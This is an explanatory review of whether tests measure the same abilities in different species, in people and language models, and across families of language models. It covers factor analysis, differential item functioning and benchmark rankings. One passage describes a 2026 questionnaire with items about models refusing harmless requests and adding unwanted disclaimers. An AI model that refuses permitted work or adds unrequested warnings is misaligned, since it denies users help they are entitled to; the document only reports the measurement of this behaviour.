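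Chimpanzees seem to have failed a test of an ability they have in a 1999 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, which Leavens and colleagues discuss. Povinelli's team expected anyone with a sophisticated understanding of attention to treat two particular directions of gaze alike. Three-year-old children did, but chimpanzees distinguished between them, so the team concluded that the chimpanzees had a poorer understanding of attention. Thomas and colleagues later gave the task to human adults, who responded like the chimpanzees. By the original reasoning, the adults would also lack a sophisticated understanding of attention, which is hard to believe.

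Buckner's remedy comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that an explanation of a mental operation shared by people and animals should apply to both. In practice, researchers should test people and animals on the same task and judge them by the same criteria. On the rotating beam task, for example, children of 30 months also do badly after a half turn, once researchers set aside the middle hiding place, which doesn't move. Since children of that age have object permanence, a dog's failure is weak evidence that dogs lack it.

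### Can one battery serve several species?

Since 2007, researchers have given all or part of the Primate Cognition Test Battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Using the same materials for every species may handicap an animal with smaller hands or no hands, but changing the materials may make the test easier or harder. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports a study in which researchers resized the materials for baboons and macaques and added control conditions. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most tasks. The species may really be that similar, or the battery may be poor at detecting how they differ.

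*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes how Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested 37 parrots and changed the procedures only where a bird's body required it. The parrots often performed at chance, even though the same species had done well in earlier studies. On the social tasks, they scored about as well as chimpanzees. The similar scores don't show that the two have similar social abilities, because animals that guess get similar scores whatever their abilities are.

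Comparing averages doesn't show whether the tasks measure the same things in each species. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues therefore analyzed the scores of the 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 of the tasks using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tasks on which the same individuals tend to do well. In both species, they found a factor for spatial tasks, such as remembering where a reward is. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, which mixed physical and social tasks, while the children had separate physical and social factors.

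If this is right, the battery fails at the configural level, the lowest level of measurement invariance, because the tasks group together differently in the two species. An average over the social tasks would then reflect a distinct social ability in children but a broader ability in chimpanzees. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a 2025 brain study, averaged 13 tasks into a single score for each of 99 chimpanzees. That score may be a useful summary, but it would blend the spatial factor with the other one.

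Guessing could also explain the missing social factor. A factor can appear only if individuals differ reliably, and animals that mostly guess do not. Suppose two social tasks measure exactly the same ability, and each consists of six choices between two cups. If children's chances of choosing correctly average 75%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their scores on the two tasks will correlate at about 0.45. If apes' chances average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation will be only about 0.06. A separate social factor would be hard to detect in these apes even if they had one. To find out whether apes have one, researchers would need social tasks that they neither mostly fail nor mostly pass.

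### Psychometrics for animals

In 2018 Völter and colleagues proposed a broader program, *comparative psychometrics*, which would use differences between individual animals to work out what tests measure. Their case study was inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response, as when a dog has to move away from food it can see to get around a fence. Researchers have many tests of this ability, but Völter and colleagues found no clear tendency for animals that do well on one to do well on the others. A low score on a single test may therefore reveal little about the animal's general self-control.

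Völter and colleagues recommended looking for *signature limits*, the points at which an ability breaks down. For example, if an animal can keep only three things in mind, its performance should drop when a fourth hiding place is added, whatever the apparatus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar 2022 proposal by Taylor and colleagues, who would compare whole patterns of errors and biases instead of counting successes. Völter and colleagues also wanted researchers to check that individual differences are stable over time, and to test several abilities with several tasks each. Two memory tests that use different equipment should then agree more closely than a memory test and an attention test that use the same equipment.

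Later work has supported part of the program. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, a 2023 study, found stable and reliably measurable differences between individual apes. Developmental conditions helped predict these differences, which fits the criticism that comparisons of apes with children ignore upbringing.

Showing which tasks measure the same ability has been harder. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (2022) reports a battery of nine nonverbal tasks for 185 preschoolers and 55 chimpanzees, with three tasks each for updating working memory, inhibition and shifting attention. In both species, the correlations between tasks were low to moderate, and tasks meant to measure the same ability did not form a distinct group. The tasks had something in common, but the researchers couldn't tell whether one, two or three factors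 best explained the results.

Small samples are part of the difficulty. If two tasks have a true correlation of 0.2, a sample of 55 chimpanzees could easily produce a correlation from about −0.07 to 0.44. With 185 children, the range is still wide, from about 0.06 to 0.33. The same uncertainty affects the debate about whether animals have general intelligence. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) point out that the implications of general intelligence for evolution depend on showing both that it is real in animals and that it is the same construct as in humans.

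Few institutions have enough apes to narrow these ranges alone, so projects such as ManyPrimates combine data from many sites. But the sites house and raise their animals differently, so researchers have to separate differences in upbringing from differences in ability within a species before they compare it with another.

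## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in language models?

Researchers can rarely test enough apes or other animals for a factor analysis, but they can run one on a language model's answers because they can give the model the same questionnaire hundreds of times in an afternoon. Some of the first direct checks of measurement invariance between people and language models used personality questionnaires.

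### Personality questionnaires

Many of these questionnaires measure the *Big Five*, a set of traits psychologists use to describe how people differ: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and open-mindedness. Respondents rate statements about themselves from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, so an extravert should agree with "I am extraverted" and disagree with "I am introverted". Researchers reverse the scores on these statements by subtracting them from 6, so that a high score always means more of the trait.

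Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used the reversed statements to check whether models respond to a statement's content. For each respondent, they subtracted the average converted score on the reversed statements from the average score on the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. Among about a million people who answered a 50-item questionnaire online, the average was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5, which is very rare among people. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89% of people, though that could be chance. The models may have learned to agree during training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

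The researchers then used the Big Five Inventory-2, which has 60 statements, 12 for each trait. Without extra instructions, a model's answers varied too little to analyze, so in the main version each model answered as 100 *personas*, short descriptions of fictional people with lines such as "I love to hike". When people take this questionnaire, their answers to statements about the same trait correlate with each other and are mostly unrelated to their answers about other traits. None of the three models' answers showed this pattern.

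The table gives the results of the confirmatory factor analysis for the runs in which a persona's earlier answers stayed in view. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how consistent the answers to a set of items are with one another, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. The researchers required a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three narrower factors per trait |
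|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

A structure with one factor per trait fits GPT-4's answers about as poorly as it fits people's. Splitting each trait into three parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, brings the human data close to an acceptable fit but makes GPT-4's fit worse. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree makes the human fit acceptable or nearly so, but the program could not find a solution for the language models. Because no language model's answers fit the human structure even when analysed separately, the questionnaire failed at the configural level, and the researchers did not go on to test for equal loadings and intercepts.

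Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and, with one factor per trait, the worst fit. This is possible because alpha depends only on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$, if the items have equal variances:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of about 0.84. If the items form two unrelated sets of six, with correlations of 0.66 within each set and 0 between them, the average is still 0.3. Alpha is therefore still about 0.84, although the items measure two different things.

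In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare factor loadings for one statement from the same questionnaire, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait is 0.60, and its next largest loading is 0.22. In 100 runs of GPT-4, its loading on open-mindedness is 0.25, about the same as its loading on neuroticism (0.24). Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. This comparison covers only one statement and a 2023 version of one model. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

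Some studies skip such checks and compare average scores. Big Five averages close to people's are weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality, because people's own averages are not far from the scale's midpoint of 3. In one reference sample, they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits. A program that answers at random averages 3. So does a program that always answers 4, if half the statements are reversed, because its answers to those are scored as 2. If a model's averages differed from people's, researchers could say that it had a different personality, so hardly any result would count against the claim that it has one.

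*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) is more favorable. The study gave models two personality questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of biographical descriptions and instructions, then checked whether the scores were reliable and related to other measures as expected. Scores from the largest models trained to follow instructions agreed well with those from established measures. Sühr and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. One of the questionnaires had 300 statements, and greater length tends to raise reliability. Google's PaLM models may also have been better at imitating the range of human personalities.

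### Tests on newer models

The Big Five describe differences between people, so they may be the wrong traits to measure in language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93, and nearly the same factors appeared in each half of the data. The overall fit was still poor, with a CFI of 0.53, so Contreras relied on the replication across halves instead.

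The questionnaire did much worse at predicting behavior. Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them on the same five qualities. Three language models rated all 2,500. The human and model ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the tested models seem to differ in ways that observers can see. But questionnaire scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it almost two standard deviations below the average model on guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

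Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models this could be chance, and the verbosity score barely predicted how many words a model wrote. Contreras had also written some items as short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies. A reliable score on this questionnaire may therefore mostly reflect how a model answers questionnaires of this kind. The 25 models include hybrids with both transformer and state space layers, but the main results pool them with ordinary transformers.

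Researchers also use questionnaires to have models stand in for survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-item survey as those people. The human data came from 263 employees. On an index of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, with no language model involved, scored 0.82. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89.

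When the researchers switched a profile's job role between manager and non-manager, the language models' answers shifted by about as much as real managers and non-managers differ. But the models used a narrower part of the answer scale than people did, and a simple classifier could tell their answers from human ones almost perfectly. For 10 of the 37 models, the factor structure of a work-engagement questionnaire was no closer to the human one than it might have been with the items shuffled. A statistical model fitted to the language models' answers predicted real employees' scores worse than guessing the average.

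### Students and chatbots on the same exam

Questions with right answers avoid the problem of respondents who agree with everything. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared students with six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tests were a 22-item high school chemistry test that 931 students had taken and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 respondents. Each chatbot received each test 20 times as a PDF file.

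On the chemistry test, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, but their scores on individual questions were very different. Students got question 17 right 48% of the time, compared with 98% for chatbots. On question 22, students scored 66% and chatbots 24%.

To check for differential item functioning (DIF), the researchers used logistic regression and matched respondents by their scores on all the other questions. They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 exam questions. These are the chemistry questions, with the explanations that two chemistry education experts gave:

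| Question | Students right | Chatbots right | Experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots avoided a common misconception, that table salt consists of atoms and not ions |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | They kept track of a solution's concentration over several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | They applied conservation of matter to the whole system |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | They followed the rules for oxidation states |
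| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | None given |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | They misread incomplete diagrams of particles |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | As for question 6 |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | They struggled with subtle wording and a long calculation |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | They missed a condition that the wording only implies |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | None given |

The chatbots gain about 1.7 points on the first four questions and lose about 2.1 on the other six. These differences nearly cancel, so the totals are similar despite very different strengths.

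The researchers also used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 exam questions. On all 20 questions that both this method and logistic regression flagged, the published labels disagree about which group the question favors. A reversed sign in the Mantel-Haenszel results is a much more likely explanation than a real disagreement between the methods, though the paper treats the disagreement as real. Under the Mantel-Haenszel labels, for example, question 17 favors students over equally able chatbots, but the chatbots almost always got it right, which leaves students almost no room to do better. The logistic regression labels agree with the raw percentages on every flagged chemistry question.

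To see how often their methods raised false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues reran the analysis 50 times for each test, with random groups of 60 students in place of the chatbots. Logistic regression never flagged a question on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged questions 5, 9 and 10 more than 10% of the time. Success on these three was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend dropping such questions before looking for DIF. Following this advice removes question 5 from the table. Mantel-Haenszel raised scattered false alarms on both tests.

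The experts' explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favored before explaining why, and they did not look at the unflagged questions, where hard diagrams may be just as common. The newer chatbots could also have seen some of the questions in training. If the explanation for questions 6 and 7 is right, reading a diagram is an auxiliary demand that may have hidden what the chatbots knew about solutions. The same score would then understate their knowledge of chemistry on some questions and perhaps overstate it on others.

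### What counts as a respondent?

The chatbot group had 120 runs, but 20 runs of one chatbot are not like 20 students. They come from the same model, so knowing one run's answers tells a researcher a lot about the other 19. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same chatbot on a question, then 120 runs from six chatbots contain about as much information as

$$\frac{120}{1 + 19\rho}$$

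independent respondents. With a correlation of 0.9, this is fewer than seven. If four of the six chatbots always get a question right and two always get it wrong, the success rate is 67%. Its standard error is about 4 percentage points if researchers count 120 respondents, but about 19 points if they count six.

The random groups of students would not have exposed this problem, because each contained 60 different people. A fairer control would take six students and copy each one's answers 20 times. The largest gaps, such as the one on question 17, are probably real for these six chatbots, but it is much less certain how far they apply to others. Contreras dealt with the same problem by giving each run less weight, so that every model counted once in the factor analysis and the effective sample was 25.

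The choice of respondent also changes what a factor means. Human factor loadings describe lasting differences between people, but no lasting trait separates one of the 100 GPT-4 runs from another. Answers differ between runs because the program picks words partly at random, and since earlier answers stayed in the model's input during each run, a chance answer early on could affect later ones. Loadings from these runs describe that process, so it is unsurprising that they differ from human loadings. The comparison doesn't settle whether GPT-4 as a whole has stable tendencies that other models lack. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

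Personas produce more variation, but the researcher introduces it. If a model played its 100 personas so well that their answers had exactly the structure found in people, the questionnaire would pass every check of invariance. This would show that the model can imitate how extraverts and introverts answer, which is useful for simulating surveys, but not whether the model itself is extraverted.

Differences between models are the closest counterpart to differences between people, since they persist from one test to the next. But models are not independent. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 of them, and many were other developers' adaptations of a small number of original models. Treating each model as a separate respondent would therefore be a mistake, as it is to treat each run as one.

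### Must models misunderstand as people do?

Several of the chemistry questions are designed to catch mistakes that students often make. A student who thinks that salt consists of atoms will probably get question 12 wrong, so a right answer is good evidence that the student doesn't believe this. It is weaker evidence about a respondent who makes different kinds of mistakes.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument about exams. An *interpretation* of a concept is a rule that sorts possible examples and statements into valid and invalid ones. People hold only a few of the many possible wrong interpretations. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when they should have 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions,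 a *keystone*, that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly. In symbols, if $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people can hold and $S$ the keystone, then for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

This doesn't cover interpretations outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a language model can have such an interpretation, it might answer the whole keystone correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that human exams are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the exam would still work if models had quite different misunderstandings, as long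 as each one led to at least one wrong answer on the keystone.

The argument doesn't require models to make human mistakes to understand something, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term *anthropocentric bias* for dismissing an ability because a model doesn't achieve it in a human way. A model with the correct interpretation passes the keystone, however it arrived at that interpretation. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should also still get about 95% on others from the same source. But we may not be able to infer from that score that the model can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

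To see how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify 50%. They also failed 40% of the tasks that required a new example and 40% of those that required editing one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

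The researchers also checked whether models contradict themselves. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In a related test using questions the models had written, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it.

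*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, which would make a definition a poor keystone even for people. It also notes that the study has no human baseline, though it says people would probably fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that adding correctly classified examples to the keystone improved its predictions only modestly. They also give examples of failures that they think no one who understood the concept would make.

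The missing human baseline still matters, because the argument is about a difference between models and people. Many people can explain what a sonnet is, write a bad one and see that it is bad, so the pattern in GPT-4o's rhymes may be more human than it looks. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends basing any claim about human-likeness on data from people, including their mistakes. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. It reexamines a claim that language models are worse than people at understanding simple statements, and argues that the earlier research overestimated the people and underestimated the models. The people and the weaker models had particular trouble with the same kind of question.

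The seven models in the main Potemkin experiment are also old by now. A more recent paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), examines a similar gap between recognizing what a character in a story knows or believes and using this to predict or judge the character's behavior. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model was right 99.4% of the time about mental states but only 27.5% of the time about behavior, and the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across models. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the applied questions. A model's correct answer about what a character believes can therefore be good evidence of applied ability on one benchmark and poor evidence on another. Interventions such as having the model reason step by step also closed part of the gap, so some of the failures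 were probably failures of performance, not competence.

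## Does a benchmark measure the same ability across families of language models?

A student and a chatbot can get the same exam score by answering different questions correctly, and so can two language models. Public leaderboards rank thousands of models by benchmark accuracy, often with margins of less than one percentage point. If some questions are easier for Llama models than for equally able Qwen models, the order of a Llama model and a Qwen model with close scores may depend on which questions the benchmark includes.

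### Finding questions that favor a family

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five benchmarks. MMLU has exam-style questions in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has difficult reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and in WinoGrande it works out what a pronoun refers to. For each benchmark, they had a record of which questions each model got right, covering between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

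To check for differential item functioning (DIF), Zheng and Yang had to compare equally able models, and matching them on total score alone would have worked poorly. If Qwen models were better at math than Llama models with the same total, every math question would seem to favor Qwen. So they gave each model a profile of 8 to 128 numbers, depending on the benchmark, that captured which kinds of question it tended to get right. They built the profiles without using family names and chose the length that best balanced simplicity against accuracy in predicting held-out answers.

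In their model, the log-odds that model $i$ from family $f$ answers question $j$ correctly are

$$\eta_{ij} + e_j + \delta_{jf}.$$

Here $\eta_{ij}$ is what the model's profile predicts for this question, $e_j$ is how easy the question is, and $\delta_{jf}$ is the advantage the family still has on it. The five families' advantages on a question add up to zero. Zheng and Yang measured a question's DIF by the gap between the most and least favored families. For example, advantages of 0.4 and −0.4 give a gap of 0.8. If a typical model with some profile has a 50% chance of success, models with the same profile from these two families have chances of about 60% and 40%.

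Next, they made a version of each benchmark from the half of its questions with the least DIF. To avoid changing the mix of subjects or making the test easier, they sorted the questions by subject and difficulty, kept half of each group, and gave the remaining questions extra weight to make up for the missing ones. They repeated the selection three times, each time recalculating the profiles from the questions they had kept, as in the purification procedure described earlier.

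To avoid choosing questions that suited the models they ranked, they also split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They chose questions using models from one half, ranked the models from the other, and then swapped the halves.

### Close rankings often reverse

Overall, the rankings hardly changed. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order.

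Results were very different for pairs within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. Some of these pairs would change order on any shorter test, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of questions from each subject and difficulty group.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) | Difference, in points |
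|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many close pairs as the low-DIF questions did. On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the close pairs reversed, so the order on the full benchmark predicted the order on the low-DIF questions little better than a coin toss would. Even among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF questions, compared with 4.5% on random questions.

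Only part of this effect comes from differences between families. In these four benchmarks, close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on low-DIF questions than on random ones. The additional effect for pairs from different families ranged from 6.7 points on BBH to 18.0 on MMLU-Pro. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers adjust for ability. With a more direct statistical method, the difference fell from 24.4 points to 9.2 on MMLU and to 7.5 on BBH, though the differences on all four benchmarks remained well beyond what random subsets would produce.

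Zheng and Yang acknowledge that the low-DIF ranking isn't necessarily better. Robitzsch and Lüdtke's objection to dropping items with DIF applies here too, since a question that favors Gemma may test a skill that Gemma models really are better at. But a half-point lead on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence that a Qwen model is more able than a Llama model.

### Which questions favor which family?

The patterns are more consistent than noise would produce. Zheng and Yang estimated each family's advantages separately in two halves of the data, and the median correlation between the halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across benchmarks. Of the fifth of questions with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. This was true even for WinoGrande, so questions can reliably favor different families without affecting close rankings any more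 than randomly selected questions would.

No family gained on every benchmark from switching to low-DIF questions. The Gemma models' average rose by about 2 points on MMLU but fell by half a point on HellaSwag. Llama models lost about 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained slightly on WinoGrande.

Like other DIF checks, this one can't rule out an advantage that affects a whole benchmark. If one family had seen every MMLU question in training, its models' profiles would simply look stronger.

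Zheng and Yang also examined whether the questions' content could explain the DIF. They took 250 questions with consistently high DIF and matched each with a low-DIF question of the same subject and similar difficulty. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labeled all 500 without being told which set each question came from. None of the ten features in the main analysis was reliably more common in either set. The biggest difference was in the share of questions about space or time, which differed by 9.6 percentage points according to one model's labels and 0.8 according to the other's. Nobody compared the labels with those of human experts, and a finer classification might still reveal a pattern.

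### Models that favor an answer

The labeling models saw only the text of each question, so they could easily have missed patterns that depend on which answer is correct. Such patterns exist in BBH. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models' answers to its 5,761 questions. One BBH task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". BgGPT got all of the first group right and none of the second, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their overall scores were similar, 49% and 51%, and match those of a program that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "No".

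Luo and colleagues found this using a model that places language models and questions on a two-dimensional map. The log-odds of a correct answer are

$$\theta_i + \beta_j - d_{ij},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the language model's overall performance, $\beta_j$ is the question's easiness, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them on the map. Suppose that $\theta_i + \beta_j$ is 2 for two questions. A model at a distance of 1 from the first question has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, while its chance on the second, at a distance of 3, is 27%. In several tasks, the questions formed separate clusters according to their correct answers.

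To see how much this affects rankings, Luo and colleagues estimated how much each language model gained or lost from its tendency to do better when particular answers were correct. One version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 answered 3,239. On 2,158 questions, only one of the two was right. Leaving out the estimated tendencies moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the Llama model from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places.

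The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. In a separate experiment with 18 models and questions from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same prompts. They chose the model's answer using the probabilities it gave either to option labels, such as "(B)", or to the full text of the options. Questions with the same correct option clustered more strongly when they scored the labels. But when they adjusted the label scores statistically, the resulting ranking's correlation with the one they got by scoring the text without showing any labels fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

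Luo and colleagues compared individual models, not families. But if Gemma models tended to favor "Yes" more than Qwen models did, questions whose answer is "Yes" would show DIF between the two families regardless of topic. Differences within a family can also be large. OpenBuddy and Smaug are both adapted from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and their BBH totals differ by only seven questions, yet OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug at logical deduction.

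### A general factor in model scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research has often explained models' performance with a small number of latent factors. These findings might seem to show that benchmarks measure the same broad ability in every family.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for latent factors in the results of 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard used MMLU-Pro, BBH and four other benchmarks:

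- **IFEval** tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.
- **MATH Level 5** has hard competition problems.
- **GPQA** has graduate-level science questions.
- **MuSR** tests reasoning about long, loosely structured stories.

Together the benchmarks have about 20,000 questions, too many for one factor analysis, so Hardy and colleagues drew hundreds of small random sets of questions and fitted six possible structures to each. They preferred a *bifactor* model, in which every answer depends on one general factor and a second factor specific to the benchmark. Its comparative fit index (CFI) averaged about 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a general factor alone and 0.34 for six unrelated abilities. A more flexible model, in which the specific factors could correlate, fitted better but was much worse at predicting answers that the researchers had set aside.

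The specific factors correspond only loosely to the benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions, so that the "GPQA" factor, for example, covered a random mixture from all six benchmarks, the bifactor model's CFI fell by only about 0.05. Much of the model's better fit therefore came from having more factors rather than from grouping the questions by benchmark.

Factor models normally assume that once we know a respondent's abilities, one right answer doesn't help us predict another. This assumption failed under all six structures. Some questions remained linked in ways the factors did not explain, which can make a score look more precise than it is. Answer preferences could be one cause, since a model that favors "Yes" will tend to get questions right when the answer is "Yes", whatever their subject. Training can also move scores on two benchmarks in opposite directions. Models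 that used a chat template, the format for conversations, did better on the IFEval factor and tended to do worse on the MuSR factor.

### Why a general factor doesn't establish invariance

A general factor can appear because models differ in size. Suppose that arithmetic and vocabulary are separate abilities that each correlate 0.8 with model size but are otherwise unrelated. Across all models, their correlation with each other will be $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and a factor analysis will find a common factor. Among models of the same size, the correlation will be zero. Similarly, an analysis of children aged 4 to 12 would find a strong factor behind height, vocabulary and shoe size, because all three increase with age.

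The leaderboard data fit this explanation. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the general factor rose strongly and consistently with a model's number of parameters. Most of the benchmark-specific factors barely changed with size, although the one for MMLU-Pro also rose. Training compute could have a similar effect, because developers usually use more of it on larger models and it can improve many skills at once. The leaderboard data did not include training compute.

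The general factor may still reflect a broad ability that larger models have and that helps with all six benchmarks. But it could affect the benchmarks differently in different families. Suppose that three benchmarks have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in one family and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in another. A single factor would account for all the correlations in each family, and an analysis of both together would find a strong general factor. Yet when ability rises by one unit, the first benchmark's score rises by 0.8 in the first family and by 0.5 in the second, so metric invariance fails.

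The intercepts could differ too. If one family's training data included many of the GPQA questions, its models could score higher on GPQA than equally able models from another family, even if the loadings were identical. Hardy and colleagues fitted their factor models to all the families together and did not compare loadings or intercepts between families, so their results describe the leaderboard as a whole.

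Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, partly because that factor absorbs leftover correlations between items. Hardy and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether this also happens with language models.

### Families are not architectures

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in benchmark scores was associated with different features of an entry. These are the main results, before adjusting for model size:

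| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| "Architecture" | 4.2% |
| Deployment type, such as chat model or merged model | 1.9% |
| Benchmark combined with contributor | 3.7% |
| Benchmark combined with "architecture" | 2.9% |
| Benchmark combined with deployment type | 4.9% |
| Other combinations and unexplained variation | about 31% |

Benchmarks accounted for a large share of the variation because some are much harder than others. A contributor is roughly the Hugging Face account that submitted a model, so the contributor share includes differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard didn't record. Contributors accounted for more variation than architectures however the researchers grouped the entries, but the estimates are imprecise. In a second analysis, the 95% intervals were 3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architectures.

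"Architecture" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this discussion. Hardy and colleagues grouped models by base architecture and generation, which gave 119 groups, so two generations of the same family could count as different architectures even if both were transformers. The 4.2% is therefore weak evidence about the difference between, say, a transformer and a state space model.

It means that some groups score higher than others on average. Those groups may simply be better, so it doesn't measure bias either. The 2.9% is more relevant to invariance, because it reflects groups that do relatively well on some benchmarks and relatively badly on others. But it could come from real strengths, and it can't show whether particular questions within a benchmark favor a group.

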